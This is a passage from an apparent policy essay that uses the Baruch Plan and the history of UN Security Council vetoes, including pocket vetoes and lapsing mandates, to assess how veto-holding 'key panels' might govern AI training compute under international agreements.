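Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, presented a counter-proposal that put disarmament before supervision. States would begin with a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. A system of supervision and sanctions would follow, and each government would pass its own laws to punish violators. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until other countries had opened their mines and plants to the authority.

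Gromyko also rejected any change to the veto, saying in July that abandoning the unanimity of the permanent members would be wrong and perhaps fatal. The American delegation replied that the proposed exception covered only atomic energy, and that unanimity would survive because each state could decide whether to sign the treaty. This argument was legally neat, but it didn't address what would happen to the Soviet Union after it signed.

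At the end of December the Commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote shows why Moscow cared so much about the veto. Without one, it would have had to trust its security to bodies in which it could count on perhaps one ally. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the proposed terms included a ban on any veto that would protect "a willful violator".

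The Commission adopted a second report in September 1947, again with ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve all three reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the endorsement was not binding. By the time the Commission's talks ended in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

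### Whether the veto sank the plan

Bechhoefer, whose history of the postwar negotiations Wu draws on, thought Baruch's demand did damage. To the Soviet Union it looked like an attack on the basis of the postwar settlement, that the great powers would act together or not at all. It also let Soviet diplomats oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend a principle that the United States itself had insisted on in San Francisco, and say less about whether they would accept inspectors.

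Bechhoefer also saw a missed opportunity in the Soviet Union's 1947 proposal that the control body make some of its inspection decisions by majority vote, "in appropriate cases". The phrase was vague, but negotiators could have asked what it covered. They might have found a compromise in which no state could veto an inspection, while the permanent members kept their veto over punishment. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness for the failure to explore this. But by her own account, he had resigned after the Commission's vote in December 1946, so at least some of the blame belongs to his successors.

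A softer line on the veto probably would not have saved the plan. The two governments also disagreed about who should own atomic plants, how far inspectors could go and when the United States would give up its bombs. Wu concludes that their plans rested on views of national interest that could not be reconciled at the time. Soviet records also support this view. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. If the United States had dropped its demand on the veto, it might only have learned sooner that Moscow didn't want a treaty.

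The exception would also have gained the United States less than Baruch suggested. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a major war under any voting rules, and Article 51 of the Charter already allowed states to defend themselves against an armed attack without the Council's permission. The American delegation itself cited this right of self-defense and suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some preparations for one. That definition might have met much of Baruch's concern about speed without changing the veto, although the Soviet Union might well have objected to it too.

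The Commission's scientific committee, which deliberately left politics out of its study, had found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible. Wu thinks the United States relied too heavily on the quality of its technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union would need in order to accept it. Designers of compute keys could make the same mistake, because a secure chip doesn't give a government a reason to put its computing under others' control.

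### The price of joining an AI agreement

The argument about soldiers is weaker for a key panel than for the Security Council, because the chips themselves enforce the panel's decisions by blocking forbidden computations. The argument about participation still applies, because a major state has to allow the panel's keys in its chips and not make chips without them. In return, it can ask for the approver status that Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on.

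How much a state can ask for depends on how well it could do outside the agreement. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to estimate this. Suppose each side values winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and the first side to break an agreement wins the race 75% of the time. They calculate that a 10% risk of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

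Suppose the present balance is worth 1, winning the race 1.5 and losing it 0, and a government that breaks the agreement has a 75% chance of winning. With no risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is better than keeping it. With a 10% risk of a catastrophe worth −1, breaking it is worth 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1, or about 0.91, which is worse than keeping it. A government that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will therefore want something more in return for joining, and a veto is an obvious thing to ask for.

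An agreement could also make leaving harder. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that an agreement could deliberately keep it that way. A country that wanted to leave would first have to rebuild part of the industry, which would give the others time to react. If governments believed this, they might accept less than a full veto, because they would be worse off outside the agreement.

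States behind in AI have a different reason to want a key. AI systems may help build better ones, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Aarne and Petrie think a lagging state may therefore want a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, and may want it early, while its army and economy still give it something to bargain with. A leading state would much rather promise not to threaten anyone's sovereignty, for example by not developing technology that could disable another country's nuclear weapons. This would let it keep its lead, but the promise would be extremely hard to verify.

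A mutual veto over computing licences is one way to give the lagging side its guarantee. Aarne and Petrie compare it with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Withholding a licence would achieve some of what a cyberattack or a missile would, with much less chance of starting a war. It would also be much easier, so a government might do it over a dispute in which it would never consider firing a missile.

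They also consider a more favourable view of the veto. If AI development could affect everyone's survival, it may be right to require every major power's consent. They think this would be easier to accept if designers could separate the chips that developers use for research from those that run existing systems, so that a refusal would stop new models without shutting down hospitals or banks. The argument is reasonable, but it gives the right to consent only to governments strong enough to get a key.

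In this respect the Baruch Plan is a better precedent than the San Francisco conference. In 1945 the strongest states demanded vetoes for themselves. In 1946 the United States, which had the atomic bomb, wanted to limit the veto, and the Soviet Union refused because it expected the other states to outvote it. A state that is behind in AI would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union.

### A council of two

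In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that includes this kind of blocking power from the start. The institute argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop progress towards it, for decades if necessary.

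An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. It would set policy and the budget, and appoint a director-general to run a technical body that tracks chips and oversees training. All of the council's active decisions would need consensus, and either member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs of fewer than 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need no permission. Runs in between would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre.

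| Decision | What it requires | Effect of one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval from both inspectors | The run cannot start |
| A lasting change to the training limits | Agreement of both Council members | The old limits stay |
| A surprise inspection of a suspected site | Agreement of both Council members | No inspection |

The director-general could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This partly answers Baruch's worry about delay, but the draft goes against him on his other worry. Because a surprise inspection needs both members' agreement, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. As another check, each country would run its own intelligence effort, and the technical body would have to give both of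 them everything it learned. Each could therefore probably find out a good deal about the other, even if it could not send in inspectors.

The veto on training runs would apply in every member country. If a French company wanted to train a medium-sized model in France, an American or a Chinese inspector could stop it, and the French government would have no vote. The Security Council at least gives ten elected members a vote, while on the Executive Council other countries could only take part in some discussions, by invitation and without a vote.

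Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on practical grounds. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. The agreement therefore needs both countries first and nearly every other country later. They expect most states to follow because of American and Chinese influence, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions as a last resort. Connally made a similar argument successfully at the San Francisco conference, where the smaller states at least had a chance to object.

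The Council could grow, because Scher and colleagues leave its final membership to negotiation. They acknowledge that the permanent members of the Security Council and other powerful countries will join only if the agreement serves their interests. Since every active decision needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably keep a third country out. Each new member would also be able to block active decisions.

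### Who could demand a key

A state's claim to a key would rest mainly on what it could withhold, and chips are the clearest example. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country that is home to one of those few AI suppliers could delay or block supplies to other countries.

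Scher and colleagues list the most relevant hardware companies in order to count their staff, but the list also shows roughly which countries hold this power. It includes Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Micron and Google from the United States, Huawei and SMIC from China, Samsung and SK Hynix from South Korea, TSMC from Taiwan and ASML from the Netherlands. If chip supply decided who got a key, Britain, France and Russia, three of the Security Council's five permanent members, would have a weak case because none of the listed companies is theirs. South Korea and the Netherlands would have a fairly strong one.

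Taiwan would have one of the strongest cases for a key, because it makes most of the world's AI chips. But it is also the least likely of these to get one, since China regards it as part of its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then follow the AI agreement's rules without having a say in them.

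Hosting data centres is another source of leverage, because the host government can refuse entry to inspectors or cut the power. This leverage may become more important as data centres grow. In 2024 Belfield projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses, and only some countries could supply that in one place. Unlike chip suppliers, hosts have most of their leverage after the chips arrive.

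Russia's claim would have to rest on something else, probably its nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie worry that states which are militarily strong but falling behind in AI might use force while they still have an advantage. Giving such a state a key could persuade it to wait, but would also reward it for being dangerous. That is an uncomfortable basis for a voting rule, though it has precedent.

Some countries would not need a veto to join. Belfield proposes an agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulations. Access to chips might be worth more than a vote to a country that can't make its own. The United States and China have their own chip companies, so this offer would give them much less reason to join.

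Neither government was close to such a bargain in 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that both were not concerned enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The chip-tracking bill before the US Congress at the end of 2026 would give no other government a say. If Aarne and Petrie are right that lagging states lose leverage over time, a government that wants a key would do better to ask for it before the United States has a working licence system.

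## Paralysis during crises

By early December 2026 the permanent members had cast at least 325 vetoes, many of them during wars that the Security Council then did little to stop. Critics blame the veto for this inaction, and if they are right, a key panel might fail to act for the same reason. The record partly supports them, but some of the vetoed drafts would have changed little even if they had passed, and much of the blocking happens without a recorded veto.

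### Eighty years of votes

Security Council Report counted 320 vetoes to the end of 2025, with a draft vetoed by two permanent members counted twice. In 2026, Russia and China vetoed a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 April and another on monitoring the sanctions against Iran on 17 September. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the Iran draft had 11 votes in favour. On 30 October, Russia alone vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, according to *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* (Arab News). These five votes bring the total to 325 vetoes on 267 drafts and amendments.

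| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990–2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 41 | 3 | 158 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 0 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 18 | 2 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Not attributed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 233 | 87 | 5 | 325 |

The split at 1990 follows *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2025), a tally on SCProcedure, the website that updates a standard handbook of Council procedure. The two unattributed vetoes were cast in private meetings in 1953 and 1996 on the choice of a Secretary-General, and the official records do not list the members that cast them.

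Other published counts differ slightly. Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) already counted 320 vetoes in April 2024, before at least four of those included in Security Council Report's figure.

The 2026 figures could also be missing a veto. Under a 2022 resolution known as the veto initiative, the General Assembly must debate each veto within ten working days. It had held 15 such debates by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*. This fits the 13 debates that Security Council Report lists through 2025, plus those on Hormuz and Iran. But the Assembly can skip the debate if it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject, as it has done on Gaza and Ukraine.

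Until 1965 the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did. Security Council Report, following the legal scholar Michael Scharf, notes that the General Assembly leaned towards the West in those years. The Soviet Union used many of its vetoes to keep new countries out of the UN, fearing they would add to the Western majority. Security Council Report counts 37 such vetoes among 96 Soviet vetoes during the Cold War, while SCProcedure counts 51 among 114. The total of 114 agrees better with both sources' overall figures.

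As former colonies joined the UN, the majority shifted. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. Together with Britain and France, it vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that punishing its government would be counterproductive.

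The change in which governments used the veto probably reflects how many votes each could count on more than how obstructive each was. A government with a friendly majority doesn't need its veto, because drafts it dislikes fail for lack of support.

Vetoes defeated only ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest in any decade. The United States was so dominant that other powers mostly accepted its lead or could not challenge it. Moscow cast no veto from March 1984 until May 1993. France and Britain have not cast one since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft that condemned the US invasion of Panama.

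The permanent members cast 36 vetoes from 1990 to 2014 and 47 from 2015 to 2024. The annual rate rose from 1.4 to 4.7, still slightly below the Cold War average of 5.3. Fourteen of the 37 drafts vetoed in the later period concerned Syria. Another reason for the rise in divided votes, according to *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2026), is that some members are now less willing to hide their disagreements from the public. If so, vetoes have increased partly because sponsors now insist on votes where earlier sponsors would have given up.

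### Syria and Ukraine

Syria's civil war began in 2011 and had killed more than 250,000 people by August 2015. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on the country since the war began, and China joined it on ten. In May 2014, the two blocked a draft that would have referred the war to the International Criminal Court.

Several later drafts concerned UN aid convoys across Syria's borders. On 10 July 2020 Russia and China vetoed a Belgian and German draft that had 13 votes in favour, and a Russian alternative got only four votes. The next day the Council adopted a second Belgian and German text by 12 votes to none, according to SCProcedure. In July 2022 Russia vetoed an Irish and Norwegian draft that had 13 supporters, and the Council then agreed on another text.

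In both years the veto was a bargaining move, and negotiations continued after it. Later in July 2022 Russia told the General Assembly that vetoes seldom reflect disagreements of principle and often come from tactical struggles in the Council. That is a fair description of those two aid votes but not of the votes on war crimes. A year later Russia vetoed another aid draft, which all ten elected members supported, and this time the authorisation lapsed.

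Russia used its veto to protect itself over Ukraine. On 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion began, it vetoed a draft resolution that would have deplored its aggression. In September it vetoed another that would have condemned the referendums it was organising in occupied parts of Ukraine. Neither draft would have imposed sanctions or sent troops. In practice, nothing stopped Russia from voting on resolutions about its own war.

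The Council did pass a resolution on Ukraine, resolution 2774, in February 2025. The United States had drafted a text calling for a swift end to the conflict, and the Council's European members proposed amendments. Russia vetoed two of them, one reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity and one calling for a just and lasting peace in line with the UN Charter. Because of these vetoes, the Council adopted a call for peace that did not mention Ukraine's territorial integrity.

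According to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*, a commentary from a civil society alliance, Russian strikes killed at least 30 civilians and injured more than 200 between 5 and 8 June 2026, and Russia blocked any meaningful response at an emergency session. The count includes no veto from that session.

### Gaza

The United States has cast most of the vetoes on Gaza. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking 250 hostages. By September 2025, the United States had vetoed six draft resolutions calling for a ceasefire.

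The ten elected members sponsored the last two of these drafts, in June and September 2025, and each received 14 votes in favour. Both drafts demanded a permanent ceasefire, the release of all hostages and an end to Israel's restrictions on aid. Before the June vote, the American representative, Dorothy Shea, said her government would not support a text that did not condemn Hamas or call on it to disarm and leave Gaza (UN Geneva, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*). By the September vote, Gaza's health authorities had reported more than 65,000 Palestinian deaths (UN News, *Security Council*).

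Russia and China also blocked drafts on Gaza. The Manila Times' *Gaza crisis* (2023) reported that they vetoed an American draft on 25 October 2023 and that a Russian draft failed the same day for lack of votes. Each side could therefore say that the other had rejected its draft.

The Council did adopt some resolutions on Gaza. Resolution 2735, adopted in 2024, set out a phased ceasefire with an exchange of hostages and prisoners and a full Israeli withdrawal. A year later Egypt, Qatar and the United States were still trying to revive that plan. The Council later adopted resolution 2803, which the General Assembly's president was still urging states to implement fully in April 2026.

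### The Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, largely stopped. By mid-April oil had risen by more than 40%, to around $100 a barrel, and the International Monetary Fund had cut its forecast for world growth.

In March the Council adopted resolution 2817, which set out obligations for Iran and had 136 co-sponsors. Russia disliked the text but abstained. Bahrain and five other Arab states then drafted a resolution on the Strait of Hormuz. Under the draft, the Council would have demanded that Iran stop attacking ships and encouraged interested states to coordinate defensive measures, such as naval escorts for merchant vessels. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed the draft, which received 11 votes in favour, with Colombia and Pakistan abstaining, according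 to UN News' *Security Council* report on the vote.

Russia complained that the draft did not mention the American and Israeli attacks, and China complained that it left out the conflict's root causes. Both also feared that other states would use the text to justify more force. Russia cited resolution 1973 of 2011, on Libya, which it thinks other governments interpreted far too broadly. Bahrain's foreign minister answered that the Council had shown the world that threats to international waterways could go without a firm response.

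The United States and Iran announced a ceasefire shortly after the vote and held direct talks in Islamabad on 11 April. Five days later, Russia and China told the General Assembly that their vetoes had prevented escalation and helped make the ceasefire possible, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. The order of events is consistent with this claim but is weak evidence for it. The announcement came so soon after the vote that mediated negotiations were probably already well advanced. The draft was also fairly mild, and a government that wanted to escort its own ships hardly needed the Council's encouragement. If the vetoes helped, they did so by denying legal cover to an attack that might not have happened anyway.

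### Blocking without a vote

A pocket veto is the threat or expectation of a veto that keeps a draft resolution from being put to a vote or weakens it beforehand. The number of formal vetoes therefore understates how often permanent members block drafts. A government that knows its draft will fail often has no reason to submit it, and the Council publishes a draft mainly when its sponsors expect it to pass.

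In Rwanda in 1994, extremists killed hundreds of thousands of people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. In April, the Council voted to withdraw most of the UN peacekeepers in the country. No permanent member vetoed a draft resolution on the massacres, but Security Council Report, drawing on work by the legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, lists Rwanda among the cases in which the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

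That list does not identify who threatened to veto what, so it is hard to say how much the threat mattered. Governments with no veto were also reluctant to send soldiers to Rwanda, so a Council that decided everything by majority vote might have failed the country too.

The evidence is clearer for Kosovo. In 1999 NATO's members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto a resolution authorising force against Yugoslavia, so NATO went to war without one. This pocket veto kept the decision out of the Council but did not stop the bombing.

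The threat of a veto can weaken a resolution before it reaches a vote, as happened with Bahrain's Hormuz draft. Bahrain's diplomats circulated six versions over nearly three weeks and postponed the vote more than once. They removed the references to Chapter VII and to "all necessary measures", language that can authorise force. Russia and China vetoed the weaker text anyway. The official count therefore includes their two vetoes but omits the stronger versions that Bahrain had already given up.

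At the end of 2026, pocket vetoes were holding up the choice of the next Secretary-General. The Council tests candidates in secret straw polls, using coloured ballots that show whether an objection comes from a permanent member. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, each of the eight candidates drew an objection from at least one permanent member, according to Kommersant's *Совбез ООН зашел в тупик*. The incumbent, António Guterres, had a month left in office. Russia and the United States both objected to the long-time favourite, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica. According to Kommersant, Russia considers her too close to the West, while the United States dislikes her economic policies and expects her to enlarge the UN's bureaucracy.

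Her rival Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had reduced the permanent members' objections to her from three to one, according to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026), but one is still enough to stop her. Because the Council had held no formal vote, none of these objections added to the total of 325.

Security Council Report suggests that a university or think tank keep a record of veto threats, noting for each whether a draft existed, what it contained, which permanent member made the threat and how. Explicit threats would be easy to record, but Security Council Report expects disagreements over remarks that one diplomat hears as a threat and another denies having meant that way.

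People also make the opposite error and report a veto that never happened. Yeni Şafak's *UN Security Council fails to pass Russian resolution on Middle East* (2026) reported that a Russian draft calling for an immediate halt to the fighting in the Middle East got four votes in favour on 11 March 2026, with the United States and Latvia against and nine members, including Britain and France, abstaining. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) called this an American veto, but a draft with four supporters fails however the United States votes. In October a Russian draft on Western Sahara failed in the same way, with three votes for, one against and 11 abstentions. Both times the United States got the result it wanted without adding to its veto count.

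### Whether the Council would have acted

Vetoes are rare compared with the Council's successful votes. On 30 November 2026 it unanimously adopted resolution 2839, which renewed sanctions on the Somali armed group al-Shabaab, according to Mereja's *UN Security Council renews al-Shabaab sanctions on Somalia*. The Council numbers its resolutions consecutively, so it has adopted more than ten for every proposal defeated by a veto. This ratio makes the Council look more effective than it is, because sponsors drop many hopeless drafts before a vote and renewing existing sanctions counts as much as imposing a ceasefire.

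Drafts that were put to a vote and failed are a better test. SCProcedure's *Draft resolutions not adopted since 1990 owing to insufficient votes* (2025) lists 31 drafts that did not get the required nine votes between 1990 and January 2025. Vetoes defeated another 67 drafts from 1990 to 2024. Nearly a third of these 98 drafts would therefore have failed even without the veto.

The effect of the other 67 drafts, had they passed, would have depended on their purpose. The case against the veto is strongest where people needed the Council's permission to act. For example, UN aid convoys needed its authorisation to enter Syria without the government's consent, so a veto could stop convoys that were ready to leave.

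The case is much weaker where the Council would only have told a great power to stop. If the February 2022 draft resolution had passed, Russian commanders would still have had the same orders from Moscow. To force them out, the Council would have needed states willing to fight a nuclear-armed country, and even Ukraine's closest supporters did not send their armies.

Gaza lies somewhere in between. Israel relied on American support, so an American vote for an immediate ceasefire might have put real pressure on the Israeli government. But most of that pressure would have come from the change in American policy. If the other 14 members could have outvoted the United States, the resolution would have passed, but Israel would still have had American support. The slow progress after resolution 2735, which the United States did not block, is a reason to doubt that another resolution would have ended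 the war.

The vetoed drafts still had some value. A binding resolution can oblige states to impose an embargo, and even a resolution that the warring parties ignore can make it harder for others to help them. The veto certainly kept the Council from using those tools in Syria and Ukraine, but it is much less certain that using them would have brought peace.

### Blocking as restraint

Defenders of the veto argue that deadlock can be better than the alternative, because the veto lets permanent members stop what they see as overreach by one another before it leads to a fight between them. Security Council Report cites Philippa Webb's 2014 article on Syria, "Deadlock or Restraint?", for this point. The Russian diplomat Anna Evstigneeva made a similar argument about Western Sahara in November 2026, describing the veto as a mechanism of deterrence and correction, according to Le360's *ONU*.

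Syria is a reasonable example. Russia sent its own forces there in 2015. If the Council had authorised other states to use force against the Syrian government before then, their aircraft might have been attacking an army that Russian aircraft were defending. It is hard to know how likely this was, since few Western governments were eager to intervene, but even a small chance of war between nuclear powers is serious.

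The Korean War also gives the argument some support. The Council could act in 1950 because the Soviet delegate was absent, and before the end of the year American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other. A Soviet veto might have kept the UN out of the war, but probably not the United States, which had its own reasons to defend South Korea.

The long absence of war between the permanent members since then is weaker evidence for the veto than it looks, because fear of nuclear weapons explains it at least as well as a voting rule does. The veto also can't restrain a great power that acts without asking the Council, as Russia did in Ukraine and the United States did in Iran. American troops had already invaded Panama when the three Western members cast their vetoes in 1989, so the vetoes only spared the United States a condemnation.

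Webb's argument is most convincing for drafts that would authorise force against a permanent member or its ally. It does little to justify blocking aid convoys, and even less to justify keeping dozens of applicants out of the UN. The Hormuz draft is a harder case, because it mentioned only defensive measures but would have encouraged countries to send warships into a strait where a war was being fought.

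### A deadlock that stops the chips

When the Security Council deadlocks, it cannot intervene, but armies can go on fighting without its permission. Members of a panel that holds start keys would have to agree before an AI computation could begin. If all of them had to sign and they were as divided as the permanent members were over Syria, the chips would stay idle.

A deadlocked panel would please people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build at all. It would fail those who want the panel to tell safe projects from unsafe ones, because a dispute over Ukraine or Taiwan could hold up a harmless run as easily as a reckless one. The pause might also come at the wrong time, since the panel could approve a dangerous project when its members are on good terms and refuse a safety experiment when they are not.

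The Syrian aid votes are closer to this situation than the votes on Ukraine or Gaza, since the convoys could not cross without the Council's approval. They also suggest how key holders might bargain. Russia's veto gave it more leverage because the other members wanted the convoys to keep running, and the next day they proposed a text that Russia would allow to pass. A company with thousands of expensive chips idle would be under similar pressure, as would its government.

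Permanent members of the Council mainly use the veto to protect themselves and their friends from action by other states. A key holder that refused to sign a training run would instead stop a rival from using its own machines. This would resemble a blockade, and could start a conflict as well as prevent one. The restraining effect that Webb describes would carry over only if the other states feared the run so much that they might otherwise attack the data centre.

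The voting record gives a rough idea of how much a looser rule would help. Between 2015 and 2024, permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts. No draft drew more than two, so ten drafts had two vetoes and 27 had one. If blocking a draft had required two permanent members, just as blocking a 4-of-5 panel would require two holders, the 27 drafts with one veto would have passed with the same votes.

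If blocking a resolution had required two vetoes, however, governments would not have cast the same votes. China often abstained when Russia vetoed alone, and it might have voted no to help its partner. The United States had no partner on the Gaza drafts of 2025, which every other member supported. Requiring two refusals, as a 4-of-5 panel would, would therefore take more power from an isolated state than from a pair of allies. The American government would have good reason to consider this before agreeing to such a panel.

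Pocket vetoes would be at least as hard to see on a panel as they are in the Security Council. A developer that expected a refusal could cancel the project, or shrink it until it no longer needed signatures. The panel might then approve nearly every request it received while never seeing the most contested ones. To show the full extent of blocking, it would have to log withdrawn and reduced requests as well as refused ones, and find out about plans that developers dropped before applying.

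## What stays in force when the panel cannot agree

The effect of a Security Council veto depends on the default outcome, meaning what stays in force when the deciding body cannot agree. Vetoing a resolution to send peacekeepers to a new country prevents the deployment. Vetoing the renewal of a mission whose mandate is about to expire ends the mission, and the peacekeepers already there have to leave. Vetoing a resolution to lift sanctions that have no end date keeps them in place for as long as the vetoing government chooses.

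### Missions that end unless the Council renews them

The Council usually gives peacekeeping missions mandates of a year or less. At each renewal, any permanent member can end the mission with a veto.

In February 1999 China vetoed a six-month extension of the UN force in Macedonia, which had about a thousand soldiers and was the UN's first force meant to prevent a war. Thirteen Council members voted for the extension and Russia abstained. China argued that the country was stable and no longer needed the soldiers, but many diplomats suspected that China objected because Macedonia had established relations with Taiwan a month earlier. The mandate ended three days after the vote, and within a month NATO was bombing neighbouring Yugoslavia. Refugees from Kosovo were soon crossing into Macedonia in huge numbers. NATO already had troops there, which may be why the UN's departure did less harm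 than it could have.

In June 2009, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have extended the UN observer mission in Georgia by two weeks to give diplomats time to find a compromise. Russia objected to language that supported Georgia's territorial integrity. The mission ended at once. Its roughly 130 military observers had been monitoring a ceasefire between Georgia and the breakaway region of Abkhazia, which Russia had recognised as a state the year before. European Union monitors stayed in the rest of Georgia but could not enter Abkhazia.

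In both cases the vetoing government got what it wanted by letting a deadline pass. The Council had allowed UN aid convoys into Syria through four border crossings since 2014, and Russia used the approaching deadline for renewal to bargain over them. Russian and Chinese vetoes reduced the four crossings to two in January 2020 and to one that July. The other members accepted each cut because the alternative was no authorised crossing at all. When the authorisation lapsed in July 2023, the Syrian government offered its own permission for the main crossing. Convoys started using it again in September, but the Syrian government could now stop them.

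Expiry dates can make agreement easier, since a government may agree to start something only because it knows it can stop it later. China and Russia might never have allowed aid convoys into Syria under an open-ended mandate. Deadlines also make the Council review periodically whether a mission is still useful. But they also mean that a mission that took years to build can end because of an unrelated dispute, such as one about Taiwan.

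A single policy can also have parts with different defaults. The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the mandate of the expert panel that investigated violations expired every year unless the Council renewed it. In talks before the March 2024 vote, Russia asked for an expiry date on the sanctions too. The other members refused, and Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. The sanctions stayed in force, but the Council no longer had experts to monitor them. A group of governments later set up its own monitoring team.

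### Western Sahara

The UN mission in Western Sahara ended on 31 October 2026, although no member of the Council had proposed ending it then. The UN had sent the mission, known as MINURSO, in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and organise a referendum on the territory's future. The ceasefire was between Morocco, which controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front, which wants independence. The referendum never took place because the two sides could not agree on who should vote.

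The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)* (2025) records that the October 2025 renewal had passed by 11 votes to none. The text took Morocco's 2007 plan for self-government under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for negotiations. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia disliked this approach but abstained, as did China and Pakistan. The mandate lasted only a year, so Russia soon had another chance to object.

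Russia vetoed a stronger United States draft that called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only feasible solution. Arab News reported that the draft would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political one that no longer prepared for a referendum. *France, USA, Royaume-Uni… Plusieurs pays regrettent le veto russe* (Le Site Info, 2026) reports that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, later told the General Assembly the draft would have extended the mandate by a year. He may have been counting the political mission as part of the extension.

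Russia vetoed the draft, which had 11 votes in favour, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). Russia's own draft, a plain one-year renewal, then failed with three votes in favour. It needed nine, so six of the 11 abstaining members would have had to support it, and even then the United States could have vetoed it.

Either text would have kept UN staff in the territory for at least another six months. Nobody proposed letting the mission lapse, but Russia apparently preferred that to a mission on American terms, and the United States preferred it to another year of the old mission.

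The Russian delegate called his vote "a life-saving veto", according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026), but it didn't save the mission. The UN began winding MINURSO down on 1 November, with about 160 military observers to send home and about 13 sites to close, according to The New Indian Express' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026). Morocco's royal palace welcomed the mission's end, while Polisario and its ally Algeria regretted it. Russia's veto blocked a text that favoured Morocco but still gave Morocco part of what it wanted.

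The loss of the mission matters, but it is limited because the ceasefire had already collapsed in 2020 and the Secretary-General's envoy is still trying to broker a settlement. The EU's complaint to the General Assembly was that the mission ended too fast, without an adequate transition period. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* notes that the Assembly could debate the veto but had no power to overturn it.

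### Sanctions that continue unless the Council lifts them

The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. In April 1991, after the war, it passed a resolution that tied lifting the embargo to Iraq's disarmament. But the Council still had to agree that Iraq had done enough, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

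David Caron, an American scholar of international law, called this problem the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. A permanent member can keep an existing measure in force by blocking its termination. A government that votes for open-ended sanctions can't take its vote back later, and has to persuade every permanent member to let the sanctions end.

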